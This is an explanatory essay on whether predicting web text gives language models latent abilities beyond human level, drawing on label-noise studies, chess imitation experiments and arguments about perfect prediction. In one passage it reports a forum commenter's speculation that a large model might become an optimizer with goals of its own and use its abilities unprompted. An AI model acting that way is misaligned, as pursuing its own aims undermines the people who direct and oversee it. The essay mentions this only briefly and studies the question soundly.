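# Whether predicting web text gives language models latent abilities that finetuning can draw out

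## Predictive pretraining, finetuning and the question about them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it by people, including web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. They then usually train it further for a narrower purpose, such as answering questions. Researchers and onlookers disagree about whether such a network can become more capable than the people whose writing it learned from. Much of the disagreement is about what the network learns from predicting text and what the later training can do with it.

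A short version of the dispute took place in 2020, in the comments under a forum post by Lukas Finnveden. The post related the scores of eight language models of different sizes on a range of language tests to how well each model predicted text, then extended the trend to models far larger than anyone had built. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023) collects that post and two follow-ups on how its forecasts were holding up. "GPT-N" stood for any future successor to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had described in 2020.

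A reader who claimed little knowledge of the field asked how a bigger model could ever become more intelligent than people if it had only their writing to learn from. The respondent agreed that a text model might be limited in the same way as an image classifier trained on human labels, which can become cheaper and more consistent than its labellers without becoming vastly better. But the respondent thought a model could plausibly surpass people if it started as a GPT-like model and was then finetuned on some other task "in an RL-like fashion" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Modelling the internet might well produce "latent superhuman ability", the respondent argued, and finetuning could then teach the model to use that ability in ways people would not. In support, the respondent noted that no single human could optimally predict every next word of internet text, so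 a model that did so would already be superhuman at that task.

It ended by warning that a large enough model, trained for long enough, might become an optimizer with goals of its own and use its abilities unprompted. The reader accepted that a model could develop abilities that don't appear in its output, and called the prospect promising, "although not very scaleable".

This is only a claim about what is possible. The answer gave no evidence that any existing model had such an ability, and it relied heavily on the assumption that a model predicts "optimally", which no real model does.

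A later reply to the same question, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Deep Blue rather than appealing to hidden skill. IBM's chess computer played much better than its programmers by doing some of the same things they tried to do, such as considering how a game might continue, but faster and more accurately. A network could likewise learn general habits of reasoning and then apply them with fewer errors. The comparison is loose. Deep Blue's programmers built it to win, and the rules of chess determined whether it had won, whereas a text predictor is trained to match what the writer actually wrote, mistakes included. Training doesn't reward more accurate reasoning where the writer went wrong unless someone changes the target, so this answer also depends on what happens after pretraining.

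### Next-token prediction and its loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, usually the largest stage of training, the model goes through the whole collection of text and repeatedly uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability.

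The measure of success is the prediction loss, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the true token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is the model's probability for that token given everything before it. A lower loss is better. If a text runs "she put the kettle on the" and the model gave probability 0.25 to the next token, "stove", the loss on that token is $-\log_2 0.25 = 2$ bits. The loss would be 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 6.6 bits at 0.01. Because the loss is large when the model gives almost no probability to the token that occurs, the way to keep the average low is to spread probability in proportion to how often each continuation occurs.

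Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, expresses the same quantity in a form that is easier to picture. A model whose loss averages 2 bits, as in the kettle case, has a perplexity of $2^2 = 4$, so it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, which makes perplexity $e$ raised to the loss. One of the models behind the 2020 extrapolation, with roughly 1.5 billion parameters, had a loss of about 2.2 in those units, or a perplexity of about 9. No predictor can reach zero loss, because the words so far do not fully determine the next one. The kettle sentence, for example, could have continued with "table".

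The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or intelligence, and it does not specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against treating the training objective as a description of what goes on inside the network. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about arithmetic, not about either of those. Similarly, pressure to predict tokens shaped the network, but the resulting procedure could be any that predicts well.

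The essay's concrete example is a study by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, the network has to track the number of characters in the current line and compare it with the expected line length. A separate internal feature for each possible count would take perhaps a hundred features for one small job, and a single feature that grows with the count would be too coarse. The researchers found an intermediate solution, in which the network represents the count as a position along a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating such curves. Nobody designed this mechanism, and Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody could have discovered it by asking Claude in a chat window.

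That is good evidence that prediction can produce a kind of internal mechanism that the model's designers did not foresee. It is much weaker evidence for latent ability, because the model already shows the skill by putting line breaks where they should go, even though the mechanism is hard to see.

### What a base model writes

A base model is a network that has been pretrained but not finetuned. A program generates text from it by sampling, which means drawing the next token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. The result continues the text roughly as its authors might have. A question on an advice forum will probably be followed by the sort of answer people give there, while text that looks like an exam paper will probably be followed by another question.

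Two participants in the 2020 comments disagreed about what a perfect predictor could do. One held that it would contain a perfect model of the average human in its training text, and so would match human performance on every task without doing much better. The other, a researcher in natural language processing, objected that the training data is found text, produced by a huge variety of processes rather than collected by giving people tasks, and that a model can interpret a prompt only as more found text of some kind. The objection seems right. "Average" is also the wrong word because a good predictor uses the text so far to infer what sort of writer produced it, and predicts accordingly, rather than blending all the writers together.

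For the same reason, the output may not show everything the network can compute. Suppose a student posts homework in which they have mixed up two steps of a calculation. The best prediction of the next line is the student's wrong answer. One way to predict it well is to work out the sum correctly and then apply the student's typical mistake. This would require at least as much arithmetic as the student has, but the sampled text would show only the mistake. Similarly, if a prompt asks the model to write as a superintelligent machine, the likely continuation is what a person would write when pretending to be one, because people wrote the training text. This is true whatever else the network might be able to do. Even a billion conversations sampled from scratch would look like those in the training data, and none would be between people far cleverer than any who have lived.

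None of this shows that a network has latent abilities. One that has only learned common student errors as phrases, without learning any arithmetic, could write the same wrong line as one that can do the arithmetic, so samples of ordinary text do not distinguish the two.

### Finetuning

Finetuning means training a base model further on a narrower goal. Developers use several methods, which differ in where the goal comes from.

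In finetuning by imitation, people write or select examples of good responses, and training continues on those examples alone, with the same prediction loss as in pretraining. The model becomes more likely to produce similar text, so it now responds to a question with an answer instead of another question. The target is still text that a person wrote or approved.

In finetuning by human preference, people judge answers instead of writing them. Developers usually train a second network to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Judging is often easier than writing, so the model can learn to give better answers than its judges could have written, but the training does little to reward correctness that the judges cannot recognise.

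With a verifiable reward, an automatic check replaces the judge. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known final answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody needs to have written the solution, or even to understand it, but the method applies directly only where such a check exists.

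The 2020 answer did not single out one of these methods, and "RL-like" covers both of those that use a reward. Imitation fits the suggestion badly because it replaces one human target with another. A verifiable reward fits it best. If a network can do something that no writer in its training text could do, the most obvious way to draw that ability out is to check the result, regardless of how people would have reached it. The section on reinforcement finetuning covers how a reward changes a network.

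### What "superhuman" can mean

People who argue about whether a model has passed human ability often have different humans in mind.

A large model has been trained on more of Wikipedia than any one person has read, and on more programming languages than any one programmer has learned, so it is likely to recall more than most people about a subject picked at random. This advantage is unsurprising, and a specialist in each subject may still know more than the model does.

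Being better than the best expert is a different achievement, and usually a narrower one. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, reached it or came close in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

Another standard is a pooled group, which may be many people whose answers someone combines, for example by majority vote, or a team whose members each handle the part they know. Such a group can outperform every one of its members. This standard is awkward for language models because a model that has learned from millions of writers is itself something like a pooled group. It could have broader knowledge than any of those writers and still contain only what some writer had already written down. The observation in the 2020 answer that no single human could predict all of the internet optimally leaves open how well a hundred thousand specialists would do if each predicted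 only the text in their own field.

Published scores do not fully settle these questions. The language researcher in the 2020 comments pointed out that on many benchmarks the "human" score comes from annotators who disagree about ambiguous questions. When a model equals such a score, this may mean only that the annotators were unreliable. None of the benchmarks in the 2020 post stretched human ability, according to the post itself, so even a perfect result on all of them would not have been direct evidence of superhuman performance. Comparisons with humans are also specific to a task, so it takes a further argument to get from superhuman next-token prediction to superhuman performance in medicine or mathematics.

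### The argument in four premises

Put more fully than in the 2020 comments, the argument for latent superhuman ability runs as follows.

1. *Optimal prediction of web text needs skills that no person has.* This is a claim about the task, and it would be true or false even if nobody had ever trained a network. Nothing guarantees that a predictor needs only as much skill as the writer. The writer has to produce one continuation, while the predictor has to give the right weight to every continuation that might have come.

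2. *Real training moves models far enough towards that optimum to form some of those skills.* Someone can accept everything about the optimum and still doubt this, because how hard a task is at its limit tells us little about how far a given network gets. A model might go on lowering its loss for a very long time by improving at facts, idiom and style. Only experiments can show which skills actual training produces, and at what point.

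3. *Such skills can be present without showing in ordinary output.* The homework example makes this conceivable, and conceivable is all it makes it. There has to be some way of telling a network that can do a thing and does not from a network that cannot do it, or "latent" becomes a word for any ability one would like a model to have.

4. *Finetuning can redirect these skills to tasks people care about.* A model that scores higher after finetuning does not by itself establish this. The reward may have drawn out an ability that was already there, which is what researchers call elicitation, or it may have taught the model a new one. Either way the finetuned model might surpass people, but only in the case of elicitation would the ability have come from predicting text.

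## Why models trained on human answers become steadier than people but stay near them

In drawing a comparison with image classifiers in 2020, the respondent claimed that a classifier trained on people's answers can do better than the typical person who supplied them, but cannot get far ahead of people in general. Both claims follow from what the training rewards.

### From noisy labels to a majority vote

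Suppose a company wants to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. It collects many photographs and pays people to label them, one person per photograph. People make mistakes, so each photograph $x$ has a distribution of possible labels $q(y \mid x)$, the share of labellers who would answer $y$ if the company asked them all. The training data contains only one draw from that distribution for each photograph, but the classifier also trains on many similar photographs that other people labelled.

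The usual loss for a classifier has the same form as the prediction loss for text: minus the log of the probability that it gave to the label. Averaged over everyone who might have labelled photograph $x$, this is

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the classifier's own probability. The expression is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. An ideal classifier therefore learns how often people would give each answer. Whether the answer is correct doesn't enter the formula.

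The classifier's accuracy depends on how it then picks an answer. If it chose at random in proportion to $q$, it would be right exactly as often as a randomly chosen labeller. Normally it gives the answer with the highest probability. For an ideal classifier, this is the answer most labellers would give, as if the whole pool had voted on every photograph, even though only one person labelled each.

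Voting is very effective when errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake on a photograph makes another person's mistake on it no more likely. Take labellers who are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. A majority of five is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

$$10 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 + 5 \times 0.7^4 \times 0.3 + 0.7^5 \approx 0.837$$

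With 25 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the pool grows. If all human error were like this, a classifier could learn nearly perfect answers from people who are wrong 30% of the time.

But people often make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose 10% of the photographs mislead most people (such as huskies standing in deep snow), so that only 20% of labellers get them right. The other 90% of the photographs are as before.

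| Who answers | Ordinary photographs | Misleading photographs | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 70% | 20% | 65% |
| Majority of 5 | 83.7% | 5.8% | 75.9% |
| Majority of 25 | 98.3% | under 0.1% | 88.4% |
| Ideal classifier | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The ideal classifier can't get past 90% with more labels of the same kind, because they only improve its estimate of what most people say, and most people are wrong about the misleading photographs. Voting even does harm on those photographs, since a single labeller gets a fifth of them right and the ideal classifier gets none.

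This limit, the human-label ceiling, is the share of items on which the most common human answer is correct. It can be far above a single labeller's accuracy, as the gain from 65% to 90% shows. The classifier stays near people only in the sense that it cannot be more accurate than the most common answer from the whole pool. The ceiling will be high on subjects where people are careless but not confused, and low where a misconception is popular.

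This argument assumes a learner that fits the labels perfectly, though, and real networks don't. A network usually labels an unfamiliar photograph by its likeness to others it has seen. If whatever misleads people about the snowy huskies doesn't affect the network, it may label them correctly, as it would any other husky. It would then exceed the ceiling because it failed to match the human labels it was trained to predict. This isn't guaranteed, and a better fit to the labels would prevent it, but the possibility means that the ceiling is strict only for a learner that fits the labels perfectly.

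### The record on ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, was the central test for image classifiers in the 2010s. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) explains that ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of a class and then asked annotators whether that class was present. This procedure can lead different annotators to make the same mistake. A person who sees a feather boa and is asked only whether the picture shows a quill may well say yes, and so may the next person. Beyer and colleagues found a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car".

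*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives an early estimate of human accuracy. It uses top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the official label is missing from five guesses. One annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, with an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 competition, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and had an error of 12.0% on a sample of 258. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right class was on the list. Whether GoogLeNet did better than people therefore depends on the annotator used for comparison, since its error rate was slightly higher than the first's and about half the second's.

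In the same comparison, the first annotator and GoogLeNet both failed on 30 of the 1,500 images. With error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%, they would both have failed on about five if their errors were independent. Some of the 30 may have had the wrong official label, so that both "failures" were correct answers, but errors clearly cluster on particular images.

Claims that image classifiers had passed human accuracy appeared in early 2015. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested them more carefully. Three of the researchers first reviewed the predictions of 72 models on about 40,000 images and marked every class that applied as correct, because about a fifth of the images have more than one right answer. Five of the researchers then trained for weeks and labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a later collection that some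 of the same researchers built by closely following the original method.

On the ImageNet half, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. The best model, which had also trained on a billion Instagram images, scored 95.5%. Models from early 2015 scored 3 to 9 points below the people. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person was right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the best network. Moving from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 changed every person's score by less than one point but lowered the best network's by almost six.

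The models in these results stay near people, as the ceiling argument predicts, but mostly because they lacked skill. The most common human answer about objects is nearly always correct, so the ceiling is close to 100%, and the networks were still some way below it. Better labels alone would not have given them the missing skill.

Beyer and colleagues came closer to testing the ceiling. They had 19 models propose labels for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers hold back for testing. Where any model disagreed with the original label, five crowd workers judged each candidate, and a statistical model combined their votes, allowing for each worker's error rate. The original labels agreed with this new standard on 90.02% of the images. Two models trained on labels of the original kind did slightly better, at 90.55% and 90.54%, and a combination of three models reached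 91.20%.

So the models scored higher than the labels they were trained on, by about half a point for the best single model. This steadying effect is small, and the test was imperfect. At least one of the two models was trained with data from outside ImageNet, and the researchers had used some of the tested models to propose the new labels. But for images of animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote, which favoured the old labels.

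They also used a model to clean the training data. They split the training images into ten parts, trained a network on nine, and dropped any image in the tenth whose label disagreed with the network's prediction, repeating this for each part. This kept about 90% of the images. A smaller network trained for a very long time reached 83.3% on the new standard with the cleaned images, compared with 81.6% with the full set. Long training on the full set gave worse results than a shorter run, presumably because the network had begun to memorise individual mistakes instead of averaging them out.

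### Copied errors

The other half of the argument is that a classifier reproduces the errors its labellers share. Beyer and colleagues found a harmless version of this among images with several right answers. Most pictures of a desktop computer, for example, also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that recognised every object in such a picture and named one at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time, because they had learned which object the labelling procedure tended to favour, which is a separate skill from recognising objects. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) similarly reports that the official label isn't what annotators consider the main object in nearly a third of images with several objects, and that in some classes models still predict the label when people disagree with it.

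Plain errors are harder to trace, because the labeller and the network can independently get a difficult picture wrong. The best evidence comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues. They had a trained team relabel the whole validation set from scratch, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They then scored models separately on images where the old and new labels agree and images where they conflict.

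EVA-02, the strongest of the classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, was right on 96.9% of the single-label images where the old and new labels agree, but on only 35.6% of those where they conflict. GPT-5.4, a general model that answers questions about text and images, scored 80.9% and 46.1%. All the models scored between 29% and 46% on the conflicting images, which Volkov and colleagues take as a sign that these images are difficult. Difficulty must be part of the explanation, but it alone would not explain why EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 16 points where the labels agree and trails it by more than 10 where they conflict. Having learned the old labels' errors would explain this reversal, which the other ImageNet-trained classifiers also show against general models. However, the annotators could see suggestions from general models during a late checking phase, and these may have pulled some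 of the new labels towards such models' answers.

Shared errors can affect most of the labels in a class. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had ecologists check 13,450 validation images of wild animals and found 12% incorrectly labelled overall, but more than 90% in some classes. If the training images for such a class are equally bad, a classifier that learns perfectly from them will be wrong about most of the animals in it. Volkov and colleagues point out that pooling crowd workers' answers by majority vote reduces random errors but not systematic ones. They cite an earlier result that on fine distinctions one expert's label is better than the average of ten from the crowd. Expert labels therefore set a higher ceiling on a model's accuracy than crowd labels do, but the experts' shared errors still limit it.

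Shared errors also distort the measurement, because a classifier more accurate than its labellers is marked wrong when it disagrees with their mistakes. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one large network had made on a carefully relabelled set of 20,000 images. They overturned 298 of them, either because the network was right or because the correct label was unclear, and its measured accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes would be obvious to a person who knew the classes, such as calling a tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

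The effect is worse in tests that researchers build from images that models get wrong, since a wrong label can make a correct answer look like a failure. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the 10,980 images in one such test, *ImageNet-Hard*, have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for errors that the checking procedure misses. A low score on this test can mean that a model is weak or that it disagrees with people who were mistaken.

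### Simple models of expert judges

Psychologists found the steadying effect long before image classifiers existed. Lewis Goldberg studied clinical psychologists' diagnoses in 1970, and Robyn Dawes studied graduate admissions decisions in 1971. Each fitted a formula to judges' past decisions, using a weighted sum of the facts the judges had seen. The formula tended to predict the true outcome better than the judge it imitated.

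At first this looks impossible, since the formula has no information except what the judge did. The explanation is that a judge applies a policy inconsistently, through tiredness, mood or distraction. Write the judge's rating as $J = M + e$, where $M$ is what the formula gives and $e$ is the rest. If $e$ is unrelated both to $M$ and to the true outcome $T$, the correlations obey

$$\text{corr}(J, T) = \text{corr}(M, T) \times \frac{\text{sd}(M)}{\text{sd}(J)}$$

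where sd is the standard deviation. If inconsistency accounts for a quarter of the variation in the judge's ratings, the last factor is about 0.87. A formula that correlates 0.40 with the outcome then belongs to a judge who correlates only about 0.35.

Here the averaging is across one person's decisions instead of across people, but it has a similar limit. If a judge gives too much weight to an applicant's interview, a formula fitted to the judge's decisions will do the same every time. The formula can also do worse than the judge. If the judge notices something real that the formula leaves out, $e$ contains information about the outcome and the equation no longer holds. A later meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, covering decades of such experiments, examined when it helps to replace a judge with a model of that judge.

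### Labels that no person supplied

The ceiling comes from the labels. The derivation does not require the classifier to be limited to human perception. Suppose the company with the wolf and husky photographs had taken its labels from DNA tests. The snowy huskies would be labeled "husky", and a classifier could learn whatever in the picture distinguishes them from wolves, including details that people overlook. The distribution $q$ would describe how often animals that look like this are huskies, and the remaining limit would be how much the photograph reveals.

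Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists had not known was possible. The labels came from patients' records, so no specialist had to see the difference. If the researchers had used specialists' guesses as labels instead, the network would have learned to reproduce those guesses.

ImageNet contains both kinds of label, which helps to explain one of its oddities. The five people in the 2020 test did worst on fine distinctions between animals, especially dog breeds. Shankar and colleagues remark that the dog labels are nonetheless good, because the dog's owner often wrote the captions they came from. An owner usually knows the breed from how they got the dog. A network trained on those labels can therefore learn distinctions that most people could not make by looking, and the networks' disadvantage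 did shrink on the animal classes. Volkov and colleagues give a clearer example, a photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper. The annotators could not tell by eye whether it showed that snake or a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to non-experts. They traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah and concluded that it was a sidewinder.

Human answers and recorded outcomes are sometimes hard to tell apart. A diagnosis in a hospital record looks like an outcome but may be one doctor's opinion, and a network that learns to predict it also learns the doctor's errors. Web text contains both answers that people thought up and outcomes that they recorded, which affects what a text predictor could learn.

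### Beating every player in the training data

A language model writes a sequence of tokens instead of giving one label, but its training target has the same form. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model that imitates people this way can outperform all of them. In their setup, each of $k$ experts gives answer $y$ to input $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A randomly chosen expert answers each training input, so with unlimited data the model learns the average of the experts' distributions. Each answer gets a reward based on its quality, and the model "transcends" the experts if its average reward $R$ is higher than the best expert's.

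Their first result is negative. If the model samples its answers directly from what it has learned, its reward is simply the average of the experts' rewards:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers it averages, so faithful imitation never beats the best expert in this setting. The same fact applies to the husky classifier that picks at random in proportion to $q$.

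The solution is to sample at low temperature. Temperature ($\tau$) is a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the likelier options. In the usual form, the program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 stay as they are at $\tau = 1$, become about 0.84 and 0.16 at $\tau = 0.5$, and about 0.97 and 0.03 at $\tau = 0.25$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the program always takes the top option, which reproduces the majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if the majority vote beats the best expert.

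They give two cases in which the vote is sure to win. One is a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random, much like Goldberg's inconsistent judges. The other is a set of experts who are each reliable in one area and guess at random elsewhere. Suppose there are ten experts, ten equally common areas and ten possible answers to each question. Each expert alone is right 19% of the time, because they know the answers to a tenth of the questions and guess a tenth of the rest correctly. For any question, the average of the ten experts' distributions gives the right answer a probability of 0.19 and each wrong answer 0.09. The right answer is always the most probable, so a model that picks the most probable answer scores 100%.

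This depends heavily on the guesses being random. If half the guesses outside an expert's own area were the same popular misconception, that wrong answer would get a probability of about 0.45 and win the vote. The proof doesn't get around the ceiling, because in this idealised setting the low-temperature model gives the answer that wins the pooled group's vote. It can be more accurate than every member but not more accurate than the group's vote.

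Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs in practice by training networks with about 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. They gave the networks only the text of the moves, with no board or rules. Each network trained only on games by players rated at or below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500 on the Lichess scale. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

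At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, though a more detailed analysis puts the 1000 network nearer 1450. Both surpassed their players only at low temperature, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

To find where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate how much lowering the temperature improved each choice of move in 100 games by the network with the 1000 cap. The chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, with little change in most positions and more than 5 points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea of voting away blunders, since a weak player may play sensibly for a while and then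 lose the game with one bad move, and different weak players blunder in different positions.

Their explanation for the failure at 1500 is that stronger players vary less. In positions common enough to count, players under the highest cap did choose more similar moves than those under the lower caps. They argue that someone rated 1000 plays roughly like someone rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but that the same relation doesn't hold between ratings of 1500 and 2000. On this view, 1500-rated players fall short of 2000 mostly because of errors they share, which voting can't remove. This is plausible but rests on three groups of games, and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. Another possible explanation is the network's size. Two networks with different caps ended up at around 1500, which may be about as well as a network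 of this size can play without a board.

Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors provides no evidence that a model could find solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising". AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess by reinforcement and, as they note, far surpassed the best earlier chess programs. Its reward depended on winning or losing, which the rules of chess determine regardless of anyone's opinion. AlphaZero and their chess model differ in size and method as well as in training target, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the gap in playing strength is very large.

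### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Majority voting is only one way to get better answers from a group than its best member could give. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three. In *denoising*, all the sources write about the same things, and their independent errors cancel. In *selection*, sources know about different things, and the model learns to answer each question as the sources that know about it would. In *generalisation*, no source knows the answer, but the model works it out by combining what several of them know.

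To test these, the researchers built an artificial world of facts about entities with made-up names, so that a model couldn't already know them. Simulated experts, each with a mix of true and false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world. The researchers then trained small language models on the paragraphs and asked the models to complete facts.

Denoising worked as it did in chess. When each of 100 experts got only 20% of the facts right, with errors scattered at random, the model got over 80% right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it stayed near the experts' level.

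Selection can succeed even where non-experts share a misconception, provided that people write more about what they know. Imagine a lawyer who is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions on cryptography, and a cryptographer with the reverse record. If questions are split evenly, each is right 60% of the time. Now suppose that the lawyer wrote 80% of the answers to legal questions in the training text, and the cryptographer 80% of those on cryptography. A faithful imitator is then right with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$ on either subject. It beats both of them without any lowering of the temperature. The negative result of Zhang and colleagues doesn't apply, because that assumed every expert is equally likely to answer every question. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of success requires

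$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ does on input $x$, and $g_a(x)$ is the chance that an answer to $x$ in the training text came from $a$. In words, whoever is better on a topic must also tend to write more about it. In the simulations, models reached nearly perfect accuracy although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their subjects. On the web this condition will hold for some topics and fail for others. People who know nothing about a disease do write about it.

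Generalisation was much harder. The researchers asked questions that chain two facts together, where no expert knew both. As examples, they included up to 80,000 chained facts that single experts did know. A larger model, with a billion parameters, had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of the new chained questions. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common entity of the right type, would have scored 20%. Rewording the paragraphs in varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, it scored above 60%. Abreu and colleagues observe that this turns the task back into selection, because some expert knew each written step.

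Neither denoising nor selection can take a model past a pooled group of people, because a large enough group can denoise just as well by voting and can match selection by passing each question to the right member. Only generalisation could exceed such a group, and that depends on how the group is allowed to work. Members who only vote or pass questions along will miss an answer that requires two people's knowledge, but the lawyer and the cryptographer may well find it if they can talk to each other. Abreu and colleagues use such a conversation to illustrate generalisation. A model's advantage would then be scale. It could combine facts from thousands of specialists who will never meet, and there are far more such combinations than any committee could discuss. The experiment gives only weak support for this, since the model mostly failed to combine two facts internally, even in a world built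 to make that as simple as possible.

The taxonomy leaves out a further possibility, which Abreu and colleagues call "skill discovery". They could not test it with their simulated experts because everything in the simulated text was something an expert believed. A model that predicts web text, however, has to account for more than people's beliefs.

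## What perfect prediction of web text would require

Web text contains chess games between computers, laboratory measurements and the products of large prime numbers. People can write these down without being able to predict them, which is the basis for the claim that optimal prediction would take skills no person has. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and assigning probabilities to the next word of all the text on the internet. He argues that this task is hard enough to require more intelligence than any of the people who wrote the text had. He cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow", and those processes include much besides people.

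A perfect predictor would not foresee every word. Let $q(x)$ be the true probability that token $x$ comes next, given the text so far, and $p(x)$ the model's probability for it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log_2 p(x) \;=\; -\sum_x q(x)\log_2 q(x) \;+\; \sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token, which is the uncertainty left after the best possible use of the text so far. The other term is zero if the model's probabilities match $q$ exactly and positive otherwise, so a perfect predictor would eliminate it but could not reduce the entropy. On a list of fair coin flips, the entropy is 1 bit per flip, and a perfect predictor does no better than someone who always says 50%. Text that is hard to predict therefore supports the argument only where greater skill would improve the predictions.

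### Answers written before their causes

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. To write "8633, 89, 97", a person picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them. A predictor is given 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. Factoring 8633 takes at most 24 trial divisions. With primes of 300 digits, a computer can do the multiplication almost instantly, but nobody knows how to factor the product on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

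A predictor that can't factor the number has to treat the digits of the first prime as nearly random, at $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits each, or roughly 1,000 bits in all. The other prime then adds almost nothing, because it follows by division. Since the product determines its factors, the entropy is close to zero, so nearly all of those 1,000 bits count as avoidable under the formula, even though nobody knows how to avoid them. "Perfect" prediction in this sense assumes unlimited computation. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers, and uses the example only to illustrate the principle. Text like this probably exists. A reader in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suggests that it occurs in tutorials on RSA, an encryption method that relies on factoring being hard.

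A related example uses a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any text into a string of fixed length. Running it forwards is easy, but there is no known practical way to run a good one backwards. If a web page gives a text and then its hash, the predictor only has to carry out the procedure, but if the hash comes first, it has to find the text. Anyone can find a common password by hashing a list of common passwords until one matches, but there is no known practical way to find a long and unusual sentence.

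Tom Shlomi, commenting on the copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the general reason for the difficulty. If a text recorded every step of a process in the order in which it happened, a predictor could do as well as possible by repeating the same steps. But texts often state an outcome before the events that produced it. The predictor then has to reason backwards from an effect $e$ to its cause $c$, and Bayes' rule shows what this involves:

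$$p(c \mid e) = \frac{p(e \mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c')\,p(c')}$$

A writer needs only one cause and the effect that follows from it, but the predictor needs the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which covers every cause that might have led to the same effect. Shortcuts sometimes exist, but nobody has found a good enough one for factoring numbers or inverting hashes.

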